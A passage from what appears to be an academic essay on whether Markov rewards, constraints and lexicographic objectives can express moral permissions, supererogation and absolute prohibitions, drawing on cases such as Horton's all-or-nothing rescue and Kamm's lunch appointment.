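| Policy | Help reward (minimum 0.5) | Restraint reward (minimum −1.5) | Verdict |
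|---|---|---|---|
| hh | 1.9 | −1.9 | Unacceptable, too much help |
| hn | 1 | −1 | Acceptable |
| nh | 0.9 | −0.9 | Acceptable |
| nn | 0 | 0 | Unacceptable, too little help |

The restraint reward is the help reward with its sign reversed, so a minimum on restraint is a maximum on help. Earlier, we reached the same verdicts using one reward with two cut-offs, but only by dropping the rule that a higher value is always at least as acceptable. Here the rule holds for each reward separately.

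Expressing the duty to treat both people alike requires a reward that compares how they are treated. Suppose the agent gets −1 for helping the first person and 1/0.9 for helping the second, where dividing by 0.9 cancels the discount. The policies hh and nn then have a value of 0, nh has a value of 1, and hn has a value of −1. Requiring a value of at least −0.5 excludes hn, which favours the first person. A second reward, with the signs reversed and the same minimum value, excludes nh.

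Miura's Proposition 1 shows that some number of rewards, each with a minimum, can pick out the acceptable policies if and only if no unacceptable policy's visitation vector lies in the convex hull of the acceptable ones. A single reward with one threshold failed for both of these duties because the hulls of the acceptable and unacceptable policies are the diagonals of a rectangle, which cross at the centre. Several rewards succeed because neither diagonal contains an endpoint of the other.

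For deterministic policies, the condition is only that the classification be consistent (Miura's Corollary 1), meaning that no acceptable policy shares a visitation vector with an unacceptable one. Consistency is enough because the vector of a deterministic policy is always a corner of the set of possible vectors, so it is never an average of other vectors.

We can also directly construct a reward that excludes a given forbidden policy, by assigning 0 to every action the policy prescribes and 1 to every other action. The forbidden policy then has a value of 0, and any policy with a different visitation vector has a value above 0. The minimum can be the lowest value of any acceptable policy. For nn, this construction produces the familiar reward of 1 for each act of help. Repeating it gives one reward per forbidden policy, which is the most that Miura's result ever requires.

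Far fewer rewards are often enough. With 20 meetings and a duty to help at least ten times, there are 431,910 forbidden policies, but a single reward for helping, adjusted for discounting, excludes them all. Another duty, described earlier, allowed the agent to start helping at any of three meetings but not to stop once it had started. No single reward and threshold can express this duty, but two rewards can. One compares the second meeting with the first, the other compares the third with the second, and a policy is acceptable only if help does not fall in either comparison.

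The corollary is too general to be very informative about morality. It applies to a random set of policies just as well as to a principled one, and a designer who needs a separate reward for every forbidden policy has in effect just listed the forbidden policies. The result is more useful when a few rewards suffice and each measures something that matters in the moral theory, such as equal treatment.

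### Coin tosses and averages

Corollary 1 does not cover policies that randomise. Suppose an official tosses a fair coin for each of two applicants to decide whether to waive a fee. Half the time, one pays and the other doesn't. Yet this policy has a value of 0 under both equal-treatment rewards, so it passes.

Adding more rewards cannot fix this. The coin-tossing policy's visitation vector is halfway between those of hh and nn, so under any reward its value is halfway between theirs. If hh and nn both meet a required minimum, so does the coin-tossing policy. It also passes the test for helping exactly one person, with values of 0.95 and −0.95, although it does so only half the time. A visitation vector records how often the agent helps at each meeting, but not how often its two choices match.

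Judging a policy by its average results can mislead when someone will follow it only once. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, contrasts a commuter with a patient. The commuter takes the same route every day and cares about the average travel time over months. The patient may have only one chance to choose a treatment, so a good average over many patients doesn't help if it goes badly. We should therefore average the totals before judging them for the commuter, but judge the totals of each run and then average the judgements for the patient.

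Equal treatment is more like the patient's case, because an official who favours the first applicant on Monday doesn't make up for it by favouring the second of two other applicants on Tuesday. So we can score each run 1 if its equal-treatment total is 0, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 1 for hh and nn, 0 for hn and nh, and 0.5 for the coin-tosser, so a cut-off of 0.9 classifies all five correctly. But this score depends on the whole run, so it is not a Markov reward.

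### Doing good within a limit

Minimums on rewards separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones but don't rank the acceptable ones. A constrained Markov decision process ranks them by one reward, which the agent maximises while keeping the others above their minimums.

This handles the dependants case, which a single reward with two thresholds could not. Suppose the dependants reward is −1 for each act of help, with a minimum of −1.5, and the help reward is 1 for each act of help. The minimum excludes hh. The help reward then gives hn, nh and nn values of 1, 0.9 and 0, and a cut-off of 0.5 separates the supererogatory policies, hn and nh, from nn, which is merely permitted. One reward determines what is permitted and another ranks the permitted options, much as in McNamara's scheme.

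An agent that maximises help within the limit still might not behave as the designer wants. If it can randomise, it does best by always helping the first person and helping the second five times in nine. Its dependants reward is then −1 − 0.9 × 5/9 = −1.5, exactly the minimum, and its help reward is 1.5, compared with 1 for hn. But it neglects its dependants about 56% of the time. With a minimum of −1, the agent gains nothing by randomising, but it can still do so. An agent that helps the first person 55% of the time and the second 50% of the time scores the same as hn and helps both in 27.5% of runs, so the designer has to rule out randomising separately.

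Skalse and Abate show when two rewards can be combined into one that ranks policies in the same way as a rule using both. Their Theorem 1 covers any rule that ranks all policies, including stochastic ones, by their values under several rewards. If some Markov reward produces the same ranking, then so does a weighted sum of the original rewards. This is because averaging two visitation vectors averages the values under every reward, so a combined value that depends only on the separate values must be a weighted sum of them, up to a constant. Skalse and Abate compare the theorem to the economist John Harsanyi's result that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if it follows expected utility theory and depends only on those utilities.

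A constrained ranking places policies that reach a minimum on a second reward above those that miss it. Policies that reach the minimum are ranked by the main reward, and the rest by how close they come to the minimum. By Corollary 5, no Markov reward reproduces such a ranking except in special cases, such as when both rewards rank policies identically.

The balance identity shows that no single reward can reproduce the ranking in the two-encounter example. Suppose the agent has a duty to help the second person. The duty reward is −1 for refusing that person, with a minimum of −0.5, and the main reward is 1 for each act of help. Both hh and nh reach the minimum, and hh ranks higher because it does more good. Both hn and nn miss it by the same amount, so they tie. A single reward that produced this ranking would give V(hn) = V(nn). By the balance identity, V(hh) + V(nn) = V(hn) + V(nh), so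 V(hh) would equal V(nh), which contradicts hh ranking above nh.

The proof also works with a minimum of 0, the strictest that any policy can reach. Skalse and Abate exclude this case from their corollary because they say no policy would meet the constraint, but hh and nh do. This correction matters for ethics because a strict duty requires exactly this minimum.

### Strict priority

A designer can also rank the rewards themselves in order of importance. A lexicographic ranking compares policies by the most important reward and uses the next one only to break ties, as a dictionary uses the second letter of a word only if the first letters match. Giving the duty to the second person priority over other help produces this ranking:

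| Rank | Policy | Duty reward | Help reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hh | 0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | nh | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | hn | −0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | nn | −0.9 | 0 |

A single reward can reproduce this ranking of the four deterministic policies. If we multiply the duty reward by 10 and add the help reward, the values are 1.9, 0.9, −8 and −9. This method works for any finite list of policies, because a large enough multiplier makes even the smallest nonzero gap in the duty reward larger than any difference in help.

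If policies can randomise, the gap between their duty rewards can be arbitrarily small. For example, an agent that always helps the first person and refuses the second 1% of the time has a duty reward of −0.009, so the lexicographic ranking puts it below nh. But with a penalty of 10, the combined reward gives it 1 + 0.891 − 0.09 = 1.801, about twice the value of nh. A penalty of 1,000 corrects this, but the same mistake recurs for an agent that refuses 0.01% of the time. Whatever the penalty, the combined reward misranks an agent whose chance of refusing is small enough. Skalse and Abate's Corollary 2 states the general result that one reward cannot reproduce a lexicographic ranking of all policies if at least two of the rewards matter and their rankings are neither the same nor exactly opposite.

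### Dropping the continuity condition

The failure occurs because strict priority violates continuity, one of the conditions that Bowling and colleagues need for a Markov reward. Strict priority ranks nh between hh and hn, but no gamble between hh and hn is exactly as good as nh. A gamble with any chance of hn is worse than nh, and a gamble with no chance of hn is just hh, which is better.

In 1954, Hausner proved that preferences that meet every condition of expected utility theory except continuity still have numerical utilities. Each outcome gets a list of numbers, and the lists are compared lexicographically. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to agents that act over time. It adds the condition that past events do not change preferences about the future, except for events after which nothing further matters. Each event then has a list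 of rewards, and a matrix replaces the discount factor. The matrix lets a higher-priority total affect a lower-priority one, but never the reverse.

Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how long the lists must be, but Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough if there is a single infinitely bad kind of outcome and preferences among the safe outcomes are continuous. Their "Safety First" condition makes any gamble with a chance of the bad outcome worse than every safe gamble. The agent first compares the probabilities of staying safe, and compares expected ordinary reward only if those are equal.

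With a suitable form of discounting, these lexicographic problems, like problems with an ordinary reward, always have a deterministic policy that is best from every start state. Constrained problems may have no such policy, because the best policy may have to randomise, as we have seen, and may also depend on where the agent starts. Suppose that helping the first person does 2 units of good, that helping the second does 1, and that the dependants reward has a minimum of −1. An agent that starts at the first meeting should help there and refuse at the second, but an agent that starts at the second meeting should help. A policy has only one rule for the second meeting, so no policy is best from both starts. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to constrained problems violating independence as well as continuity.

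This doesn't make lexicographic priority the better model of morality. If an agent's duties to its dependants leave room to help only one stranger, what it ought to do at the second meeting depends on whether it helped at the first. Strict priority for the dependants would leave no room to help anyone else, so nn would be the only best policy. Strict priority suits duties that allow no compromise, but limits are a better fit when a duty leaves some room for other aims. Shakerinava and colleagues restrict lexicographic objectives to cases where the aims cannot be traded off, which they think may be less common in practice.

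### Agreeing only about the best policies

The impossibility results concern the ranking of all policies, but a designer may care only about which policies are best. Rodriguez-Soto calls a function of a policy's values "quasi-representative" if it has the same best policies as a preference, even if it ranks the others differently. In one example, three actions give rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the first number has strict priority. The third action is best under this priority and also maximises 10x + y, although no weighted sum reproduces the whole lexicographic ranking once the agent can randomise.

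In a finite environment, a large enough penalty always gives the same best policies as strict priority. This is because there are finitely many deterministic policies, at least one of them is always among the best, and a penalty can reproduce a lexicographic ranking of any finite list. Randomising only among the best policies doesn't change the values. Corollary 2 therefore matters mainly when an agent falls short of the optimum, or when the designer doesn't know the environment well enough to choose a large enough penalty.

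Under Rodriguez-Soto's Theorem 12, a preference has a quasi-representative function if it is complete and transitive and if some policy is best in each state. The last condition can fail even in a tiny environment. In one of his examples, an agent chooses once between two actions that serve different aims. The second aim matters more, but the agent must not neglect the first completely. If it serves the first aim with probability p, it scores 2 − p/2 when p is above 0 and 1 when p is 0. Lowering p always raises the score as long as p stays above 0, so no policy is best.

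The function in the theorem need not be a weighted sum, so it need not correspond to any Markov reward. For example, there may be a duty to hold a fair lottery between two patients for a single dose of medicine. Suppose the reward is 1 if the first patient gets the dose and 0 if the second does. A function of the policy's value that peaks at 0.5 makes the fair lottery the only best policy, which no Markov reward can do.

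Rodriguez-Soto also states the theorem for functions that score each run separately, but the lottery is a counterexample to this version. Every run ends with one patient getting the dose. The fair lottery's average score is halfway between the scores of the two possible outcomes, so always giving the dose to the patient whose outcome scores higher does at least as well. Capturing the duty to hold a fair lottery requires averages, which could not capture the earlier duty of equal treatment.

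### Absolute prohibitions under risk

Strict priority looks like the natural way to represent an absolute prohibition, which no amount of good can outweigh. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) gives the example of choosing between saving a life and sparing any number of people a mild headache. Many moral theorists think one should always save the life, but it is less clear what they should say when the life is only at risk.

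Smith and Jackson raised this problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) for prohibitions such as the one on intentionally killing an innocent person. *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) describes their main case. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people, and nobody knows for sure whether he is doing it on purpose. The only way to save them is to shoot him.

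Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways an absolutist could deal with such uncertainty and finds a problem with each. One is to forbid any act that has some chance of breaking the prohibition, but this would rule out almost every act. An absolute duty to keep promises, for example, would forbid a person from going out this evening, because doing so might break a promise they have forgotten.

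Lexicographic priority is a little milder, because it requires the lowest available risk rather than zero risk, so some option is always permitted. But other considerations matter only when the risks are exactly equal. Suppose the agent has promised to help the second person, and stopping to help the first carries a one-in-a-million chance of missing the second meeting. Lexicographic priority for the promise requires the agent to walk past the first person. An agent with an ordinary penalty for breaking the promise would stop, unless the penalty were more than about 1.1 million times the reward for an act of help.

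The opposite approach applies the prohibition only when the agent is certain that an action would break it. Since hardly anything is certain, the prohibition would almost never apply.

That leaves a threshold, which corresponds to a constraint with some tolerance. Huemer objects that a threshold can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. For example, a 5% limit allows the agent to refuse help in either of two emergencies but not in both. Yet it seems that if each act is permissible whether or not the agent does the other, doing both should be permissible.

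Judging whole policies avoids the contradiction. If the limit applies to everything the agent does, whether each act is acceptable depends on whether the agent also does the other, just as a doctor may give either of two drugs but not both. But each risky act then uses up part of the limit, so the agent can take only so many. Huemer's example is criminal punishment. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought we must never knowingly punish the innocent. A court that convicts 1,000 defendants, each 99% likely to be guilty, should expect to convict about ten innocent people, and the chance that it convicts none is under 0.01%. If the court's policy as a whole could carry at most a 5% risk of convicting anyone innocent, it could convict only five such defendants.

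A defender of thresholds can reply that a prohibition on harming the innocent protects each person separately. To express this, we can give each defendant their own reward, which is −1 if the court punishes them while they are innocent, with a minimum of −0.05. Ignoring discounting, each conviction lowers one defendant's expected reward by 0.01 and leaves everyone else's unchanged, so the court can keep working. Two 3% risks to the same person would still add up and break the limit. Using separate rewards looks too convenient if one thinks that the number of people harmed matters, since the court still knows that about ten innocent people will suffer. But an absolutist who thinks that one person's claim does not grow stronger when other people have similar claims has a principled reason to keep the rewards separate.

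Another reply restricts the prohibition to intended harm, as the doctrine of double effect does. Agents may not know what their acts will cause, but perhaps they can know what they intend, in which case a ban on any risk of breaking the rule would not be too restrictive. Huemer reports Smith and Jackson's answer that people cannot be completely certain even of their own intentions. He thinks it is a more serious problem that someone who shoots the skier may know that they intend to harm him without knowing whether he is innocent. Even a policy that guarantees which action the agent takes can't guarantee the facts that make the action a killing of an innocent person.

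Some philosophers think decision theory can rescue absolutism. In *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach uses it to defend several versions of absolutism against this criticism. If a life is infinitely more important than a headache, no number of headaches can outweigh even the slightest risk to a life. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn call this untenable in *Absolutism and its Limits*, and suggest putting an upper bound on the total value of relieving headaches instead. A life can then outweigh any number of headaches, but enough headaches can outweigh a small enough risk to a life.

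An ordinary discounted reward already works this way in a finite environment. Suppose an agent can earn at most 0.01 per step for relieving headaches and loses 1 for killing someone. With a discount factor of 0.9, relieving headaches forever is worth at most 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. The agent will never accept a certain killing in exchange for relieving headaches, but it may accept up to a 10% risk of one. Raising the penalty to 1,000 lowers that limit to 0.01%. Absolutists who reject any such exchange rate will still object, but they then have to explain how anyone may act when every option carries some risk.

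## When permission depends on the other options

The examples so far have kept the agent's options fixed. But an act can be permitted in one situation and forbidden in another because of what else the agent could do. A reward then has to reflect the alternatives to an act as well as the act itself.

### The all-or-nothing problem

In 2017 the philosopher Joe Horton described a case in which two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building. You can do nothing, lose your arms saving one child, or lose your arms saving both. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, sets out the two judgements that create the problem. Doing nothing seems permissible, because the sacrifice is so large. Saving only one child seems wrong, because you could save the other as well with no further sacrifice. Yet if you could save only one child, doing so would be permissible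 and supererogatory.

We can write these verdicts as a choice function, which takes the options an agent has and returns the permitted ones.

| Available options | Permitted options |
|---|---|
| Neither, one | Neither, one |
| Neither, both | Neither, both |
| One, both | Both |
| Neither, one, both | Neither, both |

The economist Amartya Sen studied a condition on choice functions called property beta. It requires that if two options are both permitted, adding more options doesn't make just one of them wrong. Muñoz points out that Horton's case violates this condition. Saving neither and saving one are both permitted when they are the only options, but adding the option of saving both makes saving one wrong, while saving neither remains permitted.

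No complete ranking can produce these verdicts if only the highest-ranked available options are permitted. Saving neither and saving one would have to tie, since each is permitted when they are the only options. Saving both would rank above saving one, and therefore above saving neither. Saving neither would then be wrong whenever the agent could save both, but it is permitted.

A ranking with a cut-off does better, because it can match all four rows of the table. One such ranking gives saving both a value of 2, saving neither 1 and saving one 0, and permits any option within 1 of the best available. But this ranking puts saving one below saving neither, even when only one child can be saved and saving that child is supererogatory. Any values that match the table have this problem, because in the last row saving neither has to pass the cut-off and saving one has to fail it.

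A partial order also gives the right verdicts. It ranks saving both above saving one and doesn't rank saving neither against either of them. An option is permitted if no available option ranks above it. But this order doesn't rank saving one above saving neither, so it can't by itself explain why saving one is supererogatory.

Horton's case satisfies two of Sen's other conditions. Under alpha, a permitted option stays permitted when we remove other options. Under gamma, an option that is permitted in each of several sets is permitted when we combine them. If both conditions hold and every set contains at least one permitted option, we can work out what is permitted in any set by comparing options in pairs, because an option is permitted exactly when it would be permitted if paired with each alternative alone.

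### Lives and cost

One way to make these comparisons is to score each option on how many lives it saves and how much the agent sacrifices. One option then beats another if it is no worse on either score and better on at least one.

| Option | Lives saved | Arms lost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

Saving both children beats saving one, because it saves more lives for the same sacrifice. No option beats saving neither child, because each rescue requires a greater sacrifice. If we permit exactly the options that no available option beats, we get the same four verdicts as before. We can also rank the permitted options by lives saved, which makes saving one supererogatory when only one child can be saved.

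But this rule permits far too much. Suppose saving a child's life would only get your shoes wet. Refusing still burdens you less, so no option beats it and the rule permits letting the child die. Muñoz reports a similar objection to theories that say reasons to help others can recommend an act but never require it.

A better rule has to weigh the sacrifice against the good at stake. In Muñoz's own account, reasons favour and require acts, while prerogatives only permit them. An option is wrong if the reasons for some alternative outweigh the option's combined reasons and prerogatives. He illustrates this with numbers for Horton's case.

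| | Neither | One | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Prerogatives | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Saving neither has a combined weight of 11, more than the 10 for saving both, so it is permitted. Saving one has a combined weight of only 5, so it is wrong when the agent could save both. If a rescue would only get the agent's shoes wet, the prerogative to refuse might have a weight of 1. Refusing would then be wrong, because its combined weight of 2 is less than the 5 for saving one child.

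### Kamm's lunch appointment

Frances Kamm described a related puzzle in 1985. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch, and on the way you could save a life by making a great personal sacrifice. You may do nothing rather than make the sacrifice, and you may make the sacrifice rather than keep the promise. But you may not do nothing rather than keep the promise. So "permissible in a choice against" is not transitive, unlike "at least as tall as".

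Fixed weights for reasons and prerogatives can't account for both this case and Horton's. Suppose the agent can keep the promise, do nothing, save one or save both, and either rescue requires the same large sacrifice. Let r be the weight of the reasons for an option and p the weight of the prerogative.

- Keeping the promise makes doing nothing wrong, so r(keep) > r(nothing) + p(nothing).
- Saving both does not make doing nothing wrong, so r(both) ≤ r(nothing) + p(nothing).
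- Saving both makes saving one wrong, so r(both) > r(one) + p(one).
- Keeping the promise does not make saving one wrong, so r(keep) ≤ r(one) + p(one).

The first two lines imply that r(keep) is greater than r(both), but the last two imply the reverse. The same argument rules out a cut-off at a fixed distance below the best value, since such a cut-off amounts to giving every option an equal prerogative.

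Muñoz's solution is to make prerogatives comparative. You have a prerogative to do nothing rather than save a child, because you would lose your arms in the rescue, but not to do nothing rather than keep the promise, because keeping it would do you no harm.

We can express this with two new scores, the good an option does and that good minus five times the agent's sacrifice. An option is wrong if some alternative scores higher on both. Suppose that saving a life does 1 unit of good, keeping the promise does 0.1, and losing one's arms is a sacrifice of 1.

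| Option | Good | Good − 5 × cost | Verdict with all four available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | Wrong, because of keeping the promise |
| Keep the promise | 0.1 | 0.1 | Permitted |
| Save one | 1 | −4 | Wrong, because of saving both |
| Save both | 2 | −3 | Permitted |

These scores also give the right verdicts on Horton's and Kamm's original cases, and they rule out refusing to help when the sacrifice is trivial. If a rescue requires a sacrifice of only 0.001, it scores 1 and 0.995, both higher than the scores for doing nothing. The multiplier of five determines how much an agent must sacrifice for others, so an agent may keep its arms rather than save five people, but not rather than save six.

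Both scores can be totals of Markov rewards, so the rule extends to policies. A policy is permitted if no other policy has a higher value under both rewards. Fixed minimums for each reward, as in the previous section, would not work here, because any minimums that permit saving one when no other rescue is possible would also permit saving only one when the agent could save both.

The rule does not capture every intuition of this kind. In a case that Muñoz adapts from Dale Dorsey, you can rob a stranger, Roy, to buy yourself a car, rob him to save ten lives, or leave him alone. Dorsey's intuitions are that you may rob Roy to save the ten but not to buy the car, and that if you compare only the two robberies, you may choose the car. Let v be the badness of the robbery and c the weighted cost of doing without the car.

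| Option | Good | Good minus weighted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rob Roy for a car | −v | −v |
| Leave Roy alone | 0 | −c |
| Rob Roy to save ten | 10 − v | 10 − v − c |

Leaving Roy alone rules out robbing him for a car only if v is greater than c. Buying the car is permissible when you could save ten lives instead only if c is at least 10. So if both judgments are right, v is greater than 10, and leaving Roy alone rules out robbing him even to save ten lives. Muñoz avoids this result by holding that people have no prerogative to violate rights. The burden of doing without a car can then justify spending money on yourself rather than on strangers, but not robbing anyone.

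Kamm had explained the lunch case differently, arguing that saving a life has the stronger justification but keeping a promise can require more effort. Muñoz objects that this explanation fails once the agent can save two people. If saving one is more strongly justified than keeping the promise, anything that makes saving one wrong should also make keeping the promise wrong. But the option of saving both makes it wrong to save just one without making it wrong to keep the promise.

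### Whether wrong acts are always worse

Horton himself took the problem to be a conflict with a principle he held, that you ought to do a permissible act rather than a wrong one. It would follow that you ought to save neither child rather than save only one. That seems perverse when someone is willing to save one child but not both, because it discourages them from saving anyone.

In Horton's solution, your duty depends on whether you are willing to make the sacrifice. If you are willing to lose your arms to save one child, you must save both. If you are willing but won't save both, you ought to do the next best thing and save one. Doing nothing is permissible only if you are unwilling to make the sacrifice.

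Pummer objects that anyone who makes a sacrifice for others must have been willing to make it, so on this view nobody who does so ever goes beyond duty, although Horton can still treat the willingness as supererogatory. Pummer's second objection is that the view seems unfair. If two people both keep their arms and let the children die, but only one was ever willing to make the sacrifice, the view implies that only the willing person acted wrongly.

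Pummer rejects Horton's principle instead. In one of his cases, you can press a button that saves a hundred children, or another that saves the same hundred and also prevents a further child from losing a foot. Pressing either button drops you into red-hot coals, where you die in agony. Doing nothing seems permissible, and pressing the first button seems wrong because the second does more good for the same sacrifice. But it would be absurd to conclude that someone who isn't going to press the second button ought to let the hundred die. Pummer holds that pressing the first is conditionally permissible, meaning permissible given that you aren't going to press the second, but that this doesn't make it permissible outright.

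Tucker, in *The All or Nothing Ranking Reversal and the Unity of Morality*, defends the principle that permitted acts are always better than wrong alternatives. In his view, to call an act morally better is to recommend it, and an act can't be both forbidden and recommended over a permitted one. He concludes that saving one person is better than saving neither when those are the only options, but worse when the agent could also save both. Ferguson and Köhler also argue for the principle, and Faraci replies that the best theories of supererogation are in tension with their argument.

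Muñoz agrees with Pummer that saving one remains better than saving neither, even when saving only one is wrong. He considers a proposal by Seth Lazar and Christian Barry on which the option of saving both creates a new moral reason against saving only one. He thinks this is a reasonable explanation of Horton's case but does not extend to Kamm's. There, the option of keeping the promise makes both doing nothing and saving a life ways of breaking it, so a new reason against breaking the promise can't explain why only doing nothing becomes wrong.

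If values are meant to measure moral betterness, the range criterion amounts to the principle that Tucker defends and Pummer rejects. On Pummer's view, when both children can be saved, no reward can measure betterness and also separate right from wrong with a single threshold.

The choice also affects what an imperfect agent does. Suppose the reward is 2 for saving both children, 0 for saving neither and −2 for saving one. An agent that never learns how to save both will save neither. If the reward for saving one is 1 instead, the same agent will save one. The second reward doesn't classify the options correctly, but it guides the agent better when it hasn't learned to save both. The conditional permission that Pummer defends would allow an agent to save one child in these circumstances.

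### Recasting a theory as a ranking

These disputes belong to a wider one about whether any moral theory can be recast as an instruction to bring about the best outcome. Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, describes how philosophers such as James Dreier and Douglas Portmore do this. Suppose a theory forbids pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Pushing him has better later effects, because one person dies instead of five. To recast this theory, Dreier counts the act itself as part of the outcome and treats killing as bad enough to outweigh the lives saved, so the best outcome is the one in which the agent doesn't push.

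Portmore's reason for recasting theories this way is that we affect how the world goes through our actions, so it seems natural that our reasons for acting should depend on our reasons for preferring the world to go one way rather than another. Muñoz does not deny that theories can be recast, but he objects that recasting them undermines this reason for doing so. He argues that the idea that it can't be wrong to bring about the best outcome is attractive only if acting is nothing more than producing outcomes. Someone who treats killing as worse than letting die, even when killing leads to fewer deaths, has given up that view of action.

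Dreier's recipe is easy to follow with a Markov reward, because the reward can depend on the action as well as on what happens next. If each death gives a reward of −1, pushing someone to their death gives another −10, and there is no discounting, then the value of pushing the man is −11 and the value of refusing is −5.

Harder versions of the case require badness to be relative to a person or a time. In one, a villain started the trolley, so pushing the man would reduce the number of murders. In another, the agent started it, so pushing him would reduce the number of murders the agent commits. The same reward forbids pushing in both cases because the penalty applies only to the agent's own acts, and any penalty for starting the trolley came before the agent reached the bridge. This helps a designer who only wants the right verdicts, but it doesn't answer Muñoz's objection, which is about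 why anyone would want to state a theory in this form.

We can also recast Horton's case as a ranking if we include the alternatives in each option's description. "Saving the only child who can be saved" and "saving one child and leaving another to die for no reason" are then different options, which a ranking can place at different levels. Property beta is no longer violated, because no option appears in two different sets. But this method works for any theory, including one that forbids saving a child whenever the agent could have had a cup of tea instead. If we may redescribe options freely, we learn almost nothing about a theory by showing that it can be recast as a ranking.

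*What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List 2017) offers a more informative way to represent moral theories. It shows that two components can represent any theory in a very large class: which properties of the options matter in a given context, and how they matter. In Horton's case, the properties that matter might be the number of lives saved and how much the agent sacrifices, and the rule for comparing pairs would specify how they matter.

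Dietrich and List also discuss what they call the "underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content". Theories can agree about what is permitted and still explain it differently. In Horton's case, for example, a partial order, a pair of scores and a ranking that reverses can all give the same permissions. So a reward can reproduce a theory's permissions without reflecting the theory's reasons for them.

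### One reward for several environments

We can change an agent's options by changing the transition probabilities, which determine what its actions can achieve. Abel and colleagues consider a designer who wants one reward to work in several environments that have the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. Their Theorem 4.7 shows that sometimes no single reward works in all of them, even if each environment has a suitable reward of its own.

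The proof uses two environments, which we can picture as pairs of rooms. The agent starts in a separate state and moves to either room with equal probability. In the first environment, action 1 keeps it in the same room and action 2 moves it to the other. In the second, these effects are swapped. The task in both is to take action 1 in room 1 and action 2 in room 2, which leads the agent to room 1 in the first environment and room 2 in the second. If reward depends only on which room the agent is in, room 1 must have the higher reward in the first environment and room 2 must have it in the second.

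The proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone, although Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for other Markov rewards. Their example fails if the reward can depend on the action, because we can then give 0 for the required action in each room and −1 for the other. If every policy reaches every state, no such example exists under the equal criterion, because the same penalty for actions off the allowed lists works in every environment.

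But for rankings of policies, the suspicion is correct when rewards depend on the state and action. Suppose that in the two-encounter example, helping only the first person (hn) should be exactly as good as helping only the second (nh), while helping both (hh) should be better and helping neither (nn) worse. Let a be the extra reward for helping the first person instead of refusing, and b the same for the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, hn and nh are equally good if a = 0.9b. Now suppose there is also a waiting state, which the agent passes through between the encounters in one environment and skips in another. With the wait, the condition becomes a = 0.81b. Both conditions hold only if a and b are 0, and then helping both people is no better than helping neither. Each environment has a suitable reward, but no single reward works for both, so the designer has to know whether there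 will be a wait.

A designer who knows which environments the agent might face can search efficiently for a reward that works in all of them. Abel and colleagues' Proposition 4.6 combines the linear constraints from all the environments into one linear program, which either finds such a reward or shows that none exists.

Horton's case goes beyond Theorem 4.7 because the acceptable policies themselves change. In each of two buildings, the agent can do nothing, try to save one child or try to save both. In the first building, either attempt succeeds. The second differs only in that trying to save both saves just one, because only one child can be reached.

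Under the equal criterion, doing nothing must be better than trying to save one child in the first building and equally good in the second. No single Markov reward can meet both requirements, because each action has the same result in both buildings. A Markov reward can get the permissions right under the range criterion, which requires doing nothing to be better only in the first building and permits everything in the second. But that reward also gives doing nothing a higher value in the second building, where saving the child is supererogatory and should rank higher.

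### Rewards for what could have been done

A reward could handle both buildings if it took into account what the agent could have done. Skalse and Abate call tasks of this kind modal. One of their examples is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which an agent can follow without ever going back. A modal reward depends on the current state, the action and the environment's full transition function.

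For Horton's case, we could give an option 1 point for each child saved and subtract 3 for each child the agent could also have saved without further sacrifice. Doing nothing gets no penalty, because any rescue would have required a greater sacrifice from the agent.

| Situation | Do nothing | Save one | Save both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One child can be saved | 0 | 1 | Not possible |
| Two children can be saved | 0 | −2 | 2 |

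Cut-offs at −0.5 and 0.5 now sort the options correctly in both situations. Options with values below −0.5 are forbidden, those with values above 0.5 are supererogatory, and those in between are merely permitted. This reward ranks saving one above doing nothing in the first situation and below it in the second, as Tucker thinks it should.

Skalse and Abate prove (Theorem 3) that in any one environment, every modal reward has an ordinary reward that ranks all policies the same way. This ordinary reward is the modal reward with that environment's transition function plugged in, so it depends only on the state and action. But no single ordinary reward matches the modal reward's ranking in every environment, unless the modal reward is "vacuous", meaning that its dependence on the transition function never affects the ranking.

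They don't think a separate reward for each environment is good enough. To write an ordinary reward for the instruction about returning to the start, a designer would have to work out every state from which the agent can return. That takes a detailed model of the environment, whereas much of the point of reinforcement learning is to let agents pursue tasks in environments nobody has fully described. They also suggest that modal instructions may be more robust. A simulation may underestimate some risks, so an agent trained in it might be safer in the real world if it has learned to avoid both dangerous states and states from which it could quickly reach them.

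Skalse and Abate also sketch how an agent could learn a modal task. It would keep separate estimates of how well it could do at side tasks, such as returning to the start, and use them to calculate its main reward. It would learn these estimates with a method such as Q-learning, which can estimate the value of the best behaviour while the agent is doing something else. If the agent keeps exploring, the estimates should converge to the correct values. Skalse and Abate leave building and testing such an agent to future work.

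They warn that an agent might explore too little of what matters for the side tasks, because it spends most of its time on behaviour that looks best for the main task. In Horton's case, an agent that has never learned it could save both children would calculate a reward of 1 for saving one, when the correct reward is −2. It would then treat a wrong act as supererogatory.

### What a fixed environment assumes

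Most of the earlier results about which sets of policies a reward can express hold the transition probabilities fixed. This also fixes the agent's options, so the theory's verdicts are only needed for one set of options. A reward can then express which acts are permissible in Horton's case. When both children can be saved, a reward of 0 for saving neither or both and −1 for saving one meets the equal criterion.

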